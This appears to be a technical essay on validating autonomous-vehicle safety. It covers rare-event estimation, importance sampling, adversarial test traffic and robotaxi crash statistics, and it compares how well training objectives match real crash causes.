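Many forecasting models assume a smooth distribution that extends in every direction, so they give every behaviour a nonzero probability. The assumed shape determines the probability of events beyond the data. Suppose 99 per cent of drivers wander from the centre of their lane with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres and the other 1 per cent with a standard deviation of one metre. The best-fitting normal distribution has a standard deviation of about 22 centimetres. It puts the probability of a deviation of more than a metre at about 7 in a million, but the true probability is about 3 in a thousand. Recording more drivers would not reduce this error, because the deviations are not normally distributed.

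Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021), in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, looked for such errors in real traffic. They took drone recordings of cars on German motorways from the highD dataset and cut them into ten-second paths. Each model predicted a region that a car would leave with probability δ, and they compared δ with the observed rate of departures.

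The test was deliberately easy. For each test path, the training data included paths that stayed within two feet of it for the first two seconds, in similar surrounding traffic. The models also received each car's final lane, and only departures within two seconds counted, because a real planner would soon update its plan.

| Type of model | Where its predicted rates held up | What happened below that |
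|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | δ of about 0.01 and above | Highly inaccurate |
| Mixture of two to four normal distributions | Same | No improvement |
| Bounds fitted directly to the share of paths | δ above about 0.1 | Accuracy fell rapidly |

The quantal response model's noisy driver reduces to a normal distribution in this test, so it has the same problem. At low δ, the models often misjudged the probability of rare events by several orders of magnitude. The normal model also became hard to use at low δ. At about 10<sup>−7</sup>, its predicted region for one car spread into the neighbouring lanes, leaving other cars almost no room to drive alongside.

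Cheng and colleagues argue that safe driving needs a δ of 10<sup>−8</sup> or lower for each ten-second plan. The smallest value they found in earlier work was 0.001, which would allow a violation about every three hours. Bounds fitted directly to the data improved as the data grew, but the smallest accurate δ fell only in inverse proportion to the amount of driving. If that trend continued, reaching a δ of 10<sup>−8</sup> would take trillions of kilometres of driving, compared with the roughly 5 trillion kilometres that all the cars and trucks in the United States drove in 2018.

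The projection extends a measured trend far below the values of δ that the researchers could test, so the exact distance is uncertain, but a general lower bound from learning theory gives the same scaling. The target may also be too strict, because a car can leave its predicted region without hitting anyone. However, none of the models in the table held up even at a δ of 0.001.

Engineers often handle small failure probabilities with redundancy. Two independent sensors that each fail once in 10,000 uses fail together once in 100 million. Cheng and colleagues point out that engineers can't count on this when predicting what people will do, since two predictors trained on the same driving data will tend to miss the same unusual driver.

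One proposal combines learned predictions with behavioural contracts, which are rules that drivers must obey. For example, a driver must not pretend to give way to a merging car and then speed up to hit it. Contracts don't require an estimate of how often drivers mislead one another, but a sleeping driver doesn't follow them. Like the fixed limits of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, they protect only against behaviour that the rules allow.

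### Extrapolating from milder losses

Extreme value theory tries to estimate the far tail from moderately bad outcomes, which are more common. Insurers use it for floods that are worse than any on record. Under fairly general conditions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold u follow approximately a generalised Pareto distribution. This distribution has a scale σ and a shape ξ, and a larger ξ means that the largest losses are more extreme. If losses exceed u with probability P(C > u) and s = P(C > u)/α, then for a ξ other than zero

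$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \approx u + \frac{\sigma}{1-\xi}\left[1 + \frac{s^{\xi}-1}{\xi}\right]$$

The formula applies when ξ is below 1 and α is small enough for the worst fraction α to lie above the threshold. When ξ is zero, it becomes u + σ(1 + ln s).

Suppose losses exceed 20 in 1 per cent of drives, and the average excess in those drives is 10. The next table gives the estimated CVaR for two tail shapes with that average excess.

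| Level α | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 53 | 68 |
| 0.00001% | 145 | about 2,500 |

The two estimates are close just beyond the data but differ by a factor of about 17 at one drive in ten million. With 25 recorded losses above the threshold, the fitted shape parameter ξ has a standard error of about 0.2, so an analyst could barely distinguish the two shapes.

In *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) build this extrapolation into neural network training. In each round they simulate losses under the current policy, choose a threshold with a series of statistical tests, fit the distribution to the excesses, and adjust the network to lower the resulting CVaR. If no threshold passes the tests, they use the ordinary CVaR estimate. A higher threshold makes the theory more accurate but leaves fewer losses to fit.

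Pérez Mendoza and Godin tested the extrapolation on a financial problem in which a policy trades shares to offset the risk of an option. They trained two identical networks on the CVaR of the worst 0.1 per cent, one with the extrapolation and one without. On ordinary simulated markets, both had the same average error of −1.31. On 3,000 price paths from the most extreme 0.1 per cent, the extrapolation lowered the average error from 17.49 to 10.03 and the 95th percentile from 49.22 to 35.46. An advantage remained when they cut the training data from 400,000 paths to 50,000. They warn that the gain under extreme conditions does not mean overall risk falls by the same amount.

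The extreme losses in this test came mainly from sudden price jumps, which the simulator included. At the stated rate, about one training path in 40 contained a jump, so even the smallest training set had more than a thousand such paths. The method made better use of rare events in the data, but the experiment gives no evidence about events missing from the data.

A driving version would need a graded measure of danger, such as the gap to the nearest car, so that the designer could use near misses to estimate how often the gap shrinks to zero. This could work for late turns, because the same misjudgement causes both near misses and collisions. It would probably fail for the head-on car, whose driver has fallen asleep, because data on slightly late turns can't be used to estimate how often that happens. In the log of waiting cars, every loss from keeping speed is zero, so the designer has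 nothing to extrapolate from.

### Producing rare events on purpose

If a simulator already contains a hazard, a tester can use importance sampling to make it appear more often and correct for the extra frequency. The tester draws each behaviour b from a distribution Q in which the hazard is common, and multiplies its result by the weight P<sub>0</sub>(b)/Q(b). The weighted average has the same expected value as an ordinary average under P<sub>0</sub>, provided Q can produce every behaviour that contributes to that value.

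Suppose the hazard has a probability of 0.001 and the ego vehicle always crashes when it occurs. In 10,000 ordinary simulations, about ten contain the hazard, and the estimated crash rate has a relative error of about 32 per cent. If the tester samples the hazard with probability 0.1, about 1,000 simulations contain it, each with a weight of 0.01, and the relative error falls to about 3 per cent. Ordinary sampling would need about 1.1 million simulations to match that precision.

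The 3 per cent measures only the noise in the simulation. If the hazard's true probability on the road is 0.003, the estimate still settles near 0.001, about a third of the true value, because the weights come from P<sub>0</sub>. Running more simulations reduces the noise but does not correct this error.

An error of that size changes which action has the lower average cost at the left turn. If late turns happen in 3 per cent of encounters instead of 1 per cent, the average cost is 2.5 for keeping speed and about 2.0 for easing off. A simulation based on the 1 per cent rate would give high confidence that keeping speed is better. Minimising CVaR at 10 per cent leads to easing off at either rate.

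### Test traffic that is mostly natural

Importance sampling becomes inefficient when the tester changes many variables at once, because each simulation's weight is the product of one factor per changed variable. If each changed variable raises the average squared weight by 10 per cent, 100 of them raise it about 14,000-fold. A few simulations with huge weights then dominate the estimate. Motorway driving involves many vehicles choosing actions every second, so earlier tests of this kind covered only short manoeuvres by a few cars.

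*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) addresses the rarity of hazards with a simulator in which most cars behave naturally nearly all the time. At critical moments, the simulator picks the car that poses the greatest challenge to the vehicle under test and makes its dangerous manoeuvres more likely. The method works because most dangerous situations involve only a few vehicles. About 91.5 per cent of US road deaths in 2018 occurred in crashes involving one or two vehicles.

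A reinforcement learning algorithm estimates how dangerous each manoeuvre would be. It uses stand-in models of the vehicle under test because testers usually don't know how that vehicle makes decisions. Weights then correct the measured accident rate for the extra danger in the tests. Feng and colleagues report that the method matched the accuracy of natural simulation with multiple orders of magnitude less driving.

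Their natural traffic comes from recorded cars in Michigan. They kept only motorway driving at 20 to 40 metres per second, in daylight and on dry roads, which left about 186 million data points and 14,000 lane changes. In each traffic situation, a simulated car changes lane to the left or right or takes one of 31 accelerations between −4 and 2 metres per second squared, with the frequencies found in the data.

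The traffic model gives zero probability to a car that brakes harder than 4 metres per second squared. Importance sampling can't correct this, because if a tester added such a car, its weight would be zero and its crashes would not affect the estimate. The test can be unbiased with respect to the traffic model and still omit emergency braking, rain and night driving.

The model also represents lapses that last several seconds poorly, because each simulated car makes a fresh choice every second based on the positions and speeds around it. If a car has a 1 per cent chance of failing to react to a hazard each second, the model gives four failures in a row a probability of one in 100 million, although a driver looking at a phone could easily miss all four seconds. Feng and colleagues found that speeds and gaps in 20,000 kilometres of simulation closely matched the recorded data, but that comparison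 mainly tests ordinary traffic.

### Training only on the dangerous moments

Liu and Feng call the combination of rare dangerous events and very many variables the curse of rarity. In their account, the difficulty depends on how little of the data contains useful information, not on the shape of the distribution's tail. They say existing remedies for unbalanced data handle ratios up to about a thousand to one, whereas the ratio in safety-critical perception often exceeds a million to one.

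Their variance result has a short proof. Let Y be one component of the adjustment that a single sample suggests, μ its average and p the share of dangerous samples. If safe samples contribute nothing on average and the size of Y doesn't depend on danger, a batch of n samples gives estimates with variances

$$\text{all samples: } \frac{\mathbb{E}[Y^2]-\mu^2}{n}, \qquad \text{dangerous samples only: } \frac{p\,\mathbb{E}[Y^2]-\mu^2}{n}$$

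Dividing the second variance by p gives (E[Y²] − μ²/p)/n, which is at most the first variance because p is at most 1. The first variance is therefore at least 1/p times the second.

Liu and Feng's dense reinforcement learning method, published in 2023, trains the network that controls the simulated background cars mainly on safety-critical moments, because the network learns almost nothing from uneventful driving about how to challenge the vehicle under test. They report that this greatly reduces variance. But the theory doesn't help with a hazard that never occurs. If a batch contains no dangerous samples, the estimate is exactly zero and the network learns nothing from that batch.

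### Whether generative models can reach the tail

The more optimistic reply is that a good enough model can represent hazards it has never seen. Liu and Feng note that people learn to drive in under 100 hours, and they suggest that future systems might also generalise from limited experience. They see promise in large language models and vision-language models, which are trained on far more than driving logs and might use their general knowledge to fill gaps in those logs. They propose this as a research direction but do not test it, and they caution that such models sometimes produce false information.

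To a limited extent, a traffic model trained on thousands of junctions can already generate a late turn at a junction where none has been recorded, because its training data include similar turns elsewhere. ADV-0's retrained network also generated unusual paths more often than the original did. If a generator produces the late turn, the designer's total variation set can include it without anyone having thought of it first.

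A generator that can produce a hazard doesn't necessarily produce it at the right rate. Minimax training depends only on which behaviours the generator can produce, so it benefits fully from a wider range, but each new hazard also makes the policy more cautious. Average cost, CVaR and KL sets depend on the rates as well. If a model produces head-on cars ten times as often as they occur in real traffic, a policy trained at a CVaR level of 10 per cent makes the ego vehicle stop instead of easing off.

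Cheng and colleagues doubt that generative models get the rates of rare hazards right. They cite evidence that a model can fail to match the true distribution even when its training objective is nearly optimal. They also estimated that state-of-the-art models of the time would need at least a day to produce enough paths to certify safety. Faster computers can solve the problem of sampling time, but drawing more samples does not correct errors in the model's distribution.

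Checking the rates means counting real events, and estimating a probability p to within 10 per cent takes roughly 100/p encounters. For an event that happens once in 1,000 encounters, that is 100,000 encounters, which a modest fleet could record. For one in a million it is 100 million, and for one in 100 million it is 10 billion. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (July 2026) still described critical events on real roads as rare and expensive to collect.

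A company can therefore learn about late turns from driving data by counting them and correcting its model. For head-on cars, the designer can start with the 3/n bound. If head-on cars are on the list and none has appeared, stopping has the lowest worst-case average cost for the first 180 or so encounters, and keeping speed has the lowest after that. A larger log lowers the bound further, but only for hazards that a person or model has already named.

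## Which of the objectives match the causes of real crashes

Crash records are the obvious source of hazards to name, and they also bear on the argument about motives. A driver who looked away, one who took a chance and one who wanted a collision can all follow the same path into the ego vehicle's lane. But they do so at very different rates, and most of the objectives depend on the rate.

### What police reports and cameras record

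Distracted drivers were involved in 8 per cent of fatal crashes and about 12 per cent of all police-reported crashes in the United States in 2024, according to *Distracted Driving in 2024* (2026), which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) based on police reports from across the country. These figures are probably too low, because report forms differ between states, some have no field for distraction, and officers have to work out afterwards what the driver was doing. A federal estimate for 2019, based on observing people drive, put the share at 29 per cent of all crashes.

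Naturalistic studies record ordinary driving with cameras and sensors fitted to cars, so they don't depend on police reports. The 100-Car study, the first large one in the United States, followed 102 drivers around Washington, DC, for a year and about 2 million miles (*Analysis of factors affecting crash under risk scenarios*). Virginia Tech's *100-car Naturalistic Driving Study tracks drivers for a year* (2005) reports that nearly 80 per cent of the crashes involved inattention within the three seconds before the conflict began. Inattention includes fatigue as well as distraction, and fatigue contributed to 12 per cent of the study's crashes, compared with 2 to 4 per cent in most crash databases of the time. The cameras also recorded many crashes that nobody reported. But Virginia Tech notes that the study covered one region with little rural driving and had no drivers aged 16 to 17 or over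 75.

Michigan Traffic Crash Facts' table *Red Light* counts crashes at traffic signals, and the Hong Kong Transport Department's table *Vehicle involvements by driver contributory factor and severity 2025* classifies 29,595 vehicles by what their drivers did wrong.

| Cause | Share | Place and year |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction, from police reports | 12% of crashes, 8% of fatal crashes | United States, 2024 |
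| Distraction, estimated from observed driving | 29% of crashes | United States, 2019 |
| Inattention just before the conflict | Nearly 80% of crashes | 100-Car study |
| Driver disregarded the signal | 26% of crashes at signals | Michigan, 2023 |
| Inattentive driving | 22% of vehicles in crashes | Hong Kong, 2025 |
| Negligent turning | 2% of vehicles in crashes | Hong Kong, 2025 |
| Furious or dangerous driving | 0.2% of vehicles in crashes, 13% of vehicles in fatal crashes | Hong Kong, 2025 |

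The rows overlap and use different denominators, so they can't be added up or ranked precisely. In Hong Kong, nearly half the vehicles had no driver factor, presumably because another driver caused the crash. Negligent turning is the row closest to the late turn, and its figure is probably too low, because an officer may well classify a driver who misjudged a gap as inattentive. Categories also change. Great Britain has replaced its list of contributory factors, and *Reported road casualties Great Britain provisional results 2025* (2026) mentions work on why the police now use some factors more or less often than before.

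Crash statistics cover two of the hazards poorly. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Fatality Facts 2024* lists alcohol among the causes of the 39,254 US road deaths in 2024, and federal counts have long attributed roughly three in ten deaths to drunk driving. These totals don't separate drunk drivers who cross the centre line from those who run off an empty road. NHTSA counted 7,080 pedestrians killed in 2024, 18 per cent of all deaths, but its figures don't show how many stepped out from behind something.

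Red-light running differs in that many drivers choose to do it. IIHS's *Red light running* cites a 2023 survey in which 81 per cent of drivers called it very or extremely dangerous to drive through a light that had just turned red when they could have stopped safely, and 27 per cent said they had done so in the past 30 days. The drivers who had done so presumably thought the danger was small on that occasion.

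### Crashes that somebody prevented

Naturalistic studies also record near-crashes, in which a sudden manoeuvre prevented a collision. *Crashing Left vs. Right* uses 1,465 crashes and 2,272 near-crashes from SHRP 2, the second large US study, which had 3,545 participants. The rapid manoeuvre in a near-crash can be made by the participant or by any other vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist or animal. The total therefore includes mistakes that did not cause a collision because someone else reacted, but how many cannot be determined from it.

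The ratio of near-crashes to crashes is not a useful guide either. It is about 1.6 in SHRP 2 and about 11 in the cleaned 100-Car data (760 near-crashes and 68 crashes). SHRP 2 counted any contact as a crash, as well as any drive in which a tyre left the road, so its crashes are much milder on average.

The 100-Car figures allow a rough estimate of how much attention matters once a conflict has begun. Inattention preceded nearly 80 per cent of crashes and 65 per cent of near-crashes. Applied to the cleaned counts, these shares give about 54 crashes and 494 near-crashes with an inattentive driver, and about 14 and 266 without one. So about 10 per cent of the conflicts with an inattentive driver ended in a crash, compared with about 5 per cent of the others. The factor of two is uncertain because the smallest group has only 14 crashes, but it makes sense that inattentive drivers crash more often,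 since they can't brake for a hazard they haven't seen.

Most conflicts end without a collision because somebody reacts, which supports the critics of zero-sum training. But the figures are also evidence against a policy that relies on other drivers to brake, because those drivers may be looking at a phone.

### Who hits robotaxis

Reports of robotaxi crashes are the closest available record of the hazards automated vehicles meet. NHTSA has required companies to file them since 2021 under its Standing General Order. The companies write the descriptions and redact parts of them. Until June 2025, the order covered any physical contact, however slight. Only Waymo regularly publishes its driverless mileage.

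Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported 159 of them to the police. The automated vehicle struck the other party in 22 of the 159 and was probably the main contributor in 23. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68 per cent lower than the police-reported rate for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's vehicles ran into the car ahead 91 per cent less often. They were also rear-ended 40 per cent less often, though the uncertainty range runs from 65 per cent less often to 3 per cent more.

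The comparison is not exact. Around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), so the recorded human crash rate is too low and Waymo's advantage may be larger. But about half of the Waymo vehicles in these crashes were empty, which lowers Waymo's injury figures.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares types of crash instead of rates, so the analysis needs no mileage data and covers every operator. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers, depending on which crashes counted as reportable. In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated vehicles hit the car in front 0.12 times as often as they were hit from behind, compared with a ratio of 1 for human drivers.

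Jang used a language model to sort the descriptions and checked its results against the coded fields in the same reports. The damage showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only 7 of them, apparently because it followed the operator's wording. Jang therefore based the rear-end result on the coded fields. Operators' descriptions alone may not be a reliable way to decide who hit whom.

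Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) covers the most recent serious crashes. Between August 2025 and March 2026, driverless Waymo vehicles were in 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and they probably drove more than 100 million miles in that time.

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Hit from behind while waiting at a stop sign or light | 24 |
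| Hit from behind while moving | 13 |
| Hit from behind while giving way | 6 |
| Hit from behind, other | 5 |
| Hit from another direction while stopped | 12 |
| Oncoming vehicle crossed into its lane | 4 |
| Another vehicle turned left across its path | 3 |
| Hit from the side at a junction by a car or bicycle | 3 |
| Hit by a vehicle that had just collided with another | 2 |
| No contact with the Waymo vehicle | 2 |
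| Fault mixed or unclear | 4 |

Milder crashes look similar. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) found that Waymo had reported 186 crashes in Los Angeles County so far in 2026, and in 82 of them the Waymo vehicle was standing still.

Both hazards in the left-turn example appear in the table, but in a different proportion. The example assumes ten late turns for every head-on car, while in the table oncoming vehicles that crossed the line slightly outnumber left turns. However, crash reports omit the hazards that the vehicle handled. An ego vehicle that always eased off at the junction would never crash with a late-turning car, so its crash file would contain only head-on cars. A designer who set the probabilities from that file would drop the late-turn hazard, and the next policy would keep its speed at the junction. The example's head-on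 rate of one in 1,000 is also far too high, given four head-on cases in 100 million miles. Even if the vehicle met only one oncoming car per mile, the rate would be about one in 25 million.

Robotaxi records can't yet show much about deaths either. Waymo's cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a driver by the end of 2025. At the national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026), human drivers would cause about two deaths over that distance.

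### Caution as a hazard

In nearly two-thirds of the serious crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, a type of crash the left-turn example leaves out. No policy can do much about a driver who fails to brake at a red light. Some of the other crashes depend on how the ego vehicle drives. Six happened while it was giving way, and two may have followed unnecessary braking. Understanding AI concludes that Waymo's own mistakes nearly always came from excessive caution, such as stopping in a bad place.

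Suppose a car follows the ego vehicle to the junction, and in 1 per cent of stops its driver reacts too late, which adds 50 to the cost. Assume that easing off is gentle enough to avoid this, and that the driver's late reaction never coincides with a late turn or a head-on car. The cost of stopping then changes as follows.

| Objective | Keep speed | Ease off | Stop, no car behind | Stop, with a car behind |
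|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 1.5 | 2.0 | 10.4 | 10.9 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 15.0 | 11.1 | 13.9 | 18.9 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 30.0 | 21.2 | 17.8 | 27.8 |
| Minimax | 1000 | 1000 | 400 | 400 |

At the 5 per cent level, the car behind changes the best action from stopping to easing off. Under minimax, the best action is still to stop, because a rear-end crash is less severe than a head-on one. Minimax judges each action only by its worst outcome, so a second, milder hazard doesn't affect the choice, however common it is.

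The cost function also affects whether an objective matches real crashes. In October 2025, a routing error took a Waymo vehicle onto a motorway that it wasn't qualified to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. More than two minutes later, a car swung around it and hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Because nothing touched the Waymo, a reward that counts only the ego vehicle's own collisions, as CAT's does, would treat the stop as only a delay. Choosing between CVaR and minimax wouldn't correct this, because both would use the wrong cost.

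### Deliberate hostility

One of the 78 serious crashes looks intentional. An SUV cut in front of the Waymo, the Waymo stopped, and the SUV reversed into it, pulled forward and reversed into it again. At an average speed of 25 miles per hour, 100 million miles contain about 1.6 billion scenes of nine seconds, the length that CAT uses. A simulator that stages an attack in every scene exaggerates the frequency of this kind of hostility by a factor of around a billion. The factor is probably much smaller for hostility of all kinds, since the 78 crashes include only those that hurt someone or set off an airbag.

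Other records of hostility are partial. Federal prosecutors have charged dozens of people with staging collisions with lorries around New Orleans to claim compensation. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. Neither example provides a rate per mile. Brake-checking, in which a driver brakes hard to frighten or provoke the car behind, is even harder to count. The closest category in the Hong Kong table, swerving or stopping suddenly, covers 102 vehicles and includes both drivers who were avoiding a collision and drivers who had some other reason.

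The best evidence for taking bad intentions seriously comes from Hong Kong, where furious or dangerous driving accounts for 55 of 29,595 vehicles but 19 of the 148 in fatal crashes. This is a reason for an objective that accounts for severity to give such driving far more weight than its frequency suggests. But a driver can be furious or reckless without wanting to hit anyone, and police could be readier to record dangerous driving after a death because they probably investigate deaths more thoroughly than minor crashes.

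Even hostile people rarely behave like a zero-sum adversary. Someone who stages a crash for compensation wants a minor, survivable collision for which the other driver gets the blame, rather than a head-on crash. The activists with cones wanted to stop the car without hurting anyone. A zero-sum reward that counts delay as a loss does describe the activists quite well, so the nuisance behaviour that critics regard as a flaw in adversarial training has at least one real counterpart.

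### Each objective against each hazard

The next table shows whether the training traffic for each objective would contain each event and, if so, whether its frequency would be sensible. The equilibrium column assumes that drivers choose well given their own cost functions.

| Hazard | Zero-sum adversary | Equilibrium model | Noisy driver (quantal response) | CVaR or KL set around a learned model |
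|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver behind fails to brake | Only if it controls that car; far too often | No | Yes, but too rarely if the crash is severe | Yes, if the logs contain lapses |
| Oncoming driver misjudges the gap | Yes, too often | Only if the two drivers expect different equilibria | Yes, at a plausible rate | Yes, at a plausible rate |
| Driver runs a red light | Yes, too often | Only if the driver expects a clear junction | Yes, at a plausible rate | Yes, at a plausible rate |
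| Drunk or sleeping driver crosses the centre line | Yes, if the designer permits it; far too often | No | Practically never | Seldom, because logs rarely contain one |
| Pedestrian steps out from behind a vehicle | Only if the designer adds the pedestrian | Only if the model includes what each person can see | Only if the model includes what each person can see | Seldom |
| Someone rams or blocks the ego vehicle | Yes, far too often | Only if some drivers have hostile payoffs | Practically never | Practically never |
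| Debris, or the ego vehicle's own perception failure | Only if it controls objects or sensor readings | No | No | Only if the designer models it |

The zero-sum column covers the most causes. A zero-sum adversary can produce a late turn because the ego vehicle meets the same car on the same path whether the other driver wanted a crash or misjudged the distance. For coverage, then, the critics' point about motives matters less than it first appears. But motive determines how often a behaviour occurs, and how much caution is justified depends on that frequency. An adversary that takes over with probability ε can attack at a realistic overall rate, but it still uses every attack on whichever behaviour does the most harm.

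Equilibrium models are the worst match for the hazards that cause most crashes, since inattention is not a choice about how to treat the ego vehicle. They are better at capturing how drivers respond to the policy. In the game with costs for both drivers, the other driver does best to turn whenever they expect the ego vehicle to slow down. If a fleet of cars always slows down, local drivers may learn this and turn more often, and the rate of 1 per cent estimated beforehand will be too low. CVaR and KL sets around a fixed traffic model do not model this response, although they may include the new rate if α or the budget happens to allow for it.

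#### Why a lapse is not a noisy choice

The noisy driver is a good model of drivers who take a chance at a red light, but a poor model of lapses, because it makes the probability of an error fall exponentially with the error's cost. At a temperature of 157, the noisy driver comes head-on in one encounter in 1,000 if the crash has a cost of 1000. If the cars were heavier and the same crash had a cost of 2000, that probability would fall to about 1.7 in a million, although a driver who had fallen asleep would drift across the line just as often.

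A better model adds the lapses separately. Let κ be the share of encounters in which the other driver isn't attending, and L(b) the probability that an unattended car does b. Then

$$P(b) = (1-\kappa)\,P_{\text{noisy}}(b) + \kappa\,L(b)$$

where only the first term depends on costs. The attentive and inattentive groups at the junction already have nearly this form, with κ at 5 per cent. Police reports can't supply κ, since they describe only drivers who crashed. Naturalistic recordings can, because they also contain the uneventful hours in which drivers looked away and nothing happened.

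The separation is only approximate. Drivers choose when to pick up a phone, and many presumably do so when the road looks quiet, so κ may fall somewhat as the danger rises. But once the driver is looking down, the error that follows does not fall as the cost rises.

#### What a learned traffic model can supply

CVaR and KL sets do well when the hazard is common enough to record, as red-light running is. IIHS cites a count of 3.2 violations an hour per junction at 19 junctions without red-light cameras, so ten cars that each spent eight hours at such junctions would be present for about 250 violations. Most would be harmless, but a model trained on them would learn that cars enter on red, and CVaR could then multiply the rate. Crossing the centre line is much rarer, with four serious crashes in perhaps 100 million miles.

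Hidden pedestrians are a problem for a different reason. Traffic models predict the movements only of road users that the sensors have already seen, so a child behind a van is not in the model's input. In January 2026, a Waymo vehicle struck a child near a school in Santa Monica after braking from 17 to 6 miles per hour. Waymo said that a human driver could not have stopped as quickly. Understanding AI raises the relevant question of whether the vehicle should have been going more slowly on that street at drop-off time. A rule like the one Kamran and colleagues used, which assumes there is a road user just beyond the visible area, addresses that question directly, but none of the four columns does.

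Most of these methods don't cover hazards without a driver. A game between drivers can't generate a sofa on the road, because a sofa has no payoffs. Most also miss the ego vehicle's own mistakes, which aren't part of the traffic. When an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, its software first struggled to identify her and then failed to predict that she would cross, according to Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine. More recently, a Waymo vehicle stopped after detecting an emergency vehicle that may not have existed, and a driver hit the Waymo from behind. Fan and colleagues come closest to covering such failures with adversaries that alter observations, as do Ham and Ahn with sets sized by perception uncertainty. However, Fan and colleagues' adversaries alter the readings in whatever way causes a crash, while real perception errors come from particular objects, angles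 and weather.

### A comparison that would settle the matter

The table compares the traffic each objective uses in training, but a policy can sometimes handle hazards it never met there. Pinto and colleagues' controllers, for example, coped with changes in friction after training only against pushes. Settling the dispute therefore needs an experiment that trains the same network in the same simulator for the same number of steps and changes only the objective.

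Researchers comparing the policies first need to match them on ordinary driving, because any policy can reduce crashes by going slowly, and several of the published gains came with lower speeds. They would adjust α, τ, ε or the size of the set until every policy had, for example, the same average delay in ordinary traffic, and then compare how the policies handled hazards.

In the left-turn example, suppose each policy is allowed an average loss of 1 when the other car waits. One policy eases off every time, while another keeps its speed nine times out of ten and stops the tenth time, which causes the same average delay.

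| Policy | Delay when the other car waits | Cost of a late turn | Cost of a head-on car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps speed | 0 | 50 | 1000 |
| Always eases off | 1 | 2 | 1000 |
| Stops one time in ten, otherwise keeps speed | 1 | 46 | 940 |

At the original rates, easing off saves 0.01 × 48 = 0.48 per encounter compared with keeping speed. Stopping one time in ten saves 0.01 × 4 + 0.001 × 60 = 0.10. The two policies are equally cautious, but easing off saves nearly five times as much. Comparing always easing off with always stopping would hide this because those policies are not equally cautious, and stopping would do better on the severity of head-on crashes and worse on delay.

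The second requirement is a set of real hazards that no policy has trained on, sorted by type. Leaving out one type at a time would test the claim that a policy prepared for hostile cars also copes with sleeping drivers. The scenes would have to include near-crashes as well as crashes, to avoid the bias in robotaxi files towards hazards that current software can't handle. Other vehicles would need to react to the ego vehicle only if their drivers were attentive. The researcher should account for severity in the results, then weight each type by its estimated rate on the road.

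Sample size is a practical difficulty, because reliably telling a crash rate of 20 per cent from one of 15 per cent takes about 900 separate scenes per policy, or fewer if all the policies face the same scenes. Jang's collection has 2,450 robotaxi incidents, but the automated vehicle was standing still in 58 per cent of the crashes that Teoh and colleagues read. If that share holds for Jang's collection, the vehicle was moving in only about 1,000 of the incidents. The reports describe these crashes in words, so someone would have to reconstruct the vehicles' paths, and many involve only slight contact. The SHRP 2 recordings would add 2,272 near-crashes, though in those a human driver made the decisions instead of the policy.

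Each objective would also need several training runs, because crash rates vary from run to run, as they did in ADV-0's tests. Five runs for each of five objectives would require 25 trained policies, not counting any trained to tune parameters.

No published study appears to have run this comparison. The tests of ADV-0 on dangerous scenes mined from Waymo's data come closest, but they included no policy trained on CVaR or in a general-sum game, and they did not first match the policies on ordinary driving.
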